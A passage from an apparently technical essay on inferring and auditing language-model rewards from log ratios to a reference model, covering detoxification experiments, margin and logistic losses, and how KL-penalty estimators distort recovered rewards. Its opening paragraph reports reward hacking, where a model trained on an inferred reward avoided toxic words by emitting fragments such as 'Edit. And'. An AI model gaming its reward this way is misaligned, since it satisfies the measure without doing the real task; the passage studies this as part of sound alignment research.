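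In the third stage, training on the reward from the first round led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced coherent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for detoxification, but it can't show that the reward is the true one. Every reward in the same class has the same optimal policy, and rewards that differ only on other subjects would also pass this test.

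### Learning from failures

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, also infers a reward from pairs of expert and baseline texts, but gives extra weight to "failures", which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. It makes a stronger claim about ambiguity, describing the benefit as "provable identifiability gains".

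One version of the method requires the expert's text to score higher than the baseline's by at least a margin M, and by a larger margin M_fail if the pair is a failure. Patel and colleagues' theorem is that the stricter requirement leaves fewer possible rewards, but so would any added requirement, including a mistaken one. The rewards it removes differ from the remaining ones only in scale. If a reward meets the margin M on every pair, multiplying it by M_fail/M gives a reward that meets the stricter margin everywhere and ranks every text as before. The stricter requirement therefore rules out no ranking and no ratio of reward gaps. Patel and colleagues mention in an appendix that the margin is arbitrary and can be rescaled together with the weights.

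The other version uses a logistic loss and makes it steeper for failures by lowering a temperature τ. The proof relies on the claim that a lower τ always raises the loss, log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), where Δ is the gap in reward, but this is true only when the pair is ranked wrongly. For a near tie with Δ = 0.5, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.474 to 0.313. The proof is correct that multiplying the loss on failures by a constant greater than 1 raises it. But a smaller set of rewards below a fixed loss is again no sign of new information, because doubling the loss on every pair would also shrink the set.

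Treating failures as errors has a further problem. Even when the expert is an exact optimum, some of its texts have a lower true reward than the baseline's. In Example 1, this happens in 18.75% of pairs. These pairs help determine the size of the reward gaps. If we count the pairs of y₃ and y₁ among them twice, the apparent odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the estimated gap falls from 1.386 to 0.693.

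The experiments partly support the method. The table gives results for Pythia-410M. F1 measures accuracy in classifying texts as toxic. The last column gives a STARC distance from the true reward, so lower is better.

| Method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, standard | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Logistic, standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Margin, failures found with true labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
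| Logistic, failures found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Margin, failures found by the method itself | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Logistic, failures found by the method itself | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The self-supervised version has the highest distance in Patel and colleagues' table, although their text says it has the lowest. The distance fell only when toxicity labels identified the failures, and those labels are outside information about the reward. Ambiguity did not visibly shrink either, since the distances varied more between training runs with the new method than with the standard ones. The new method did improve classification, and the improvement carried over to training. A small model trained on the new reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

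### Models that are not KL optima

Both audits use the formula for the KL optimum, but many models are not KL optima. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even when training includes a KL penalty, developers sample responses and update the policy step by step rather than compute the exact optimum. The meaning of the log ratio then depends on the details of the training.

Some developers drop the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several recent works that argue for this, on the grounds that models trained to reason at length naturally move away from their starting point. As with the distillation teachers trained without a penalty, the log ratio of such a model depends on how training moved it before stopping. Suppose a developer trains the three answers of Example 1 by plain gradient ascent on their logits. The first step changes each logit in proportion to

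π_ref(y|x) × [r(x,y) − average reward].

How much an answer's probability changes in training therefore depends as much on its starting probability as on its reward. If the starting model almost never writes a particular excellent answer, training hardly changes that answer's probability, and an auditor would find almost no reward for it.

Other developers keep a penalty but change the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* does this because the penalty increasingly dominates as training goes on, and Lambert also mentions earlier checkpoints as possible references. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, goes further and has no fixed reference at all. Each update stays close to whichever version of the model generated the data. If every step reached its optimum for the same reward r, the policy after n steps would be proportional to

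π_ref(y|x) exp(n r(x,y)/β).

The log ratio to the starting model would still rank answers correctly, but with an effective KL coefficient of β/n. An auditor who knew β but not n would get the scale of the reward wrong. If the reward changed during training, the log ratio would reflect the sum of all the rewards used.

This result can fail when the update works token by token. Zhang's token-level version adjusts each token's probability according to its advantage under the old policy, without accounting for how the new policy will continue. In Example 2, with all reward on the last token, one such step gives B a probability of 0.286 instead of 0.4. Ac then has a probability of 0.357 and Be has 0.257, so the log ratios rank Ac above Be, although Be has the higher reward. Zhang notes that the two versions agree only if certain normalising terms have the same sum for every response.

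A penalty may also fail to do what its developers intended. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines how software estimates the KL from sampled text. One common choice puts the plain log ratio directly in the loss. Its gradient averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to 1, so on average the model trains as if there were no penalty. In the paper's experiments, this setting was often unstable. An auditor who found β = 0.1 in the training configuration would wrongly assume that the penalty had worked.

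Another choice, which the widely used method GRPO made popular, puts the estimate π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π) in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is also biased. For one-token answers, the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two models in the opposite order from the intended penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) likewise finds that this estimate leads to a reversed KL, and calls the effect incidental. The optimum under the reversed penalty satisfies

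r(x,y) = constant − β π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x).

The reward is then a function of the probability ratio itself, so the ratio's logarithm gives distorted reward gaps. The table shows each kind of training applied to Example 1 with β = 1, where the true reward rises by 0.693 at each step.

| Training | Log-ratio step, y₁ to y₂ | Log-ratio step, y₂ to y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Intended KL penalty, at the optimum | 0.693 | 0.693 |
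| Same, then repeated with the result as reference | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Reversed penalty, at the optimum | 0.464 | 0.892 |
| No penalty, one gradient step of size 1 | 0.303 | 0.173 |

In the first two rows, an auditor recovers the reward up to scale. In the last two, the auditor gets the ranking right, but no choice of β makes the recovered reward gaps match the true ones.

An auditor who knows the training reward can test whether a model is at the KL optimum. If it is, plotting the log ratios of several answers to one prompt against their rewards gives a straight line with slope 1/β, and the slope is the same for every prompt. Zhang uses the scatter around this line as a training loss, which is zero only at the optimum. If the points don't lie on a line, the log ratio still accurately measures how the model's behaviour differs from the reference model's. The auditor can then conclude, for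 example, that training made one answer eight times as likely relative to another, but needs other evidence to conclude that training rewarded it more.
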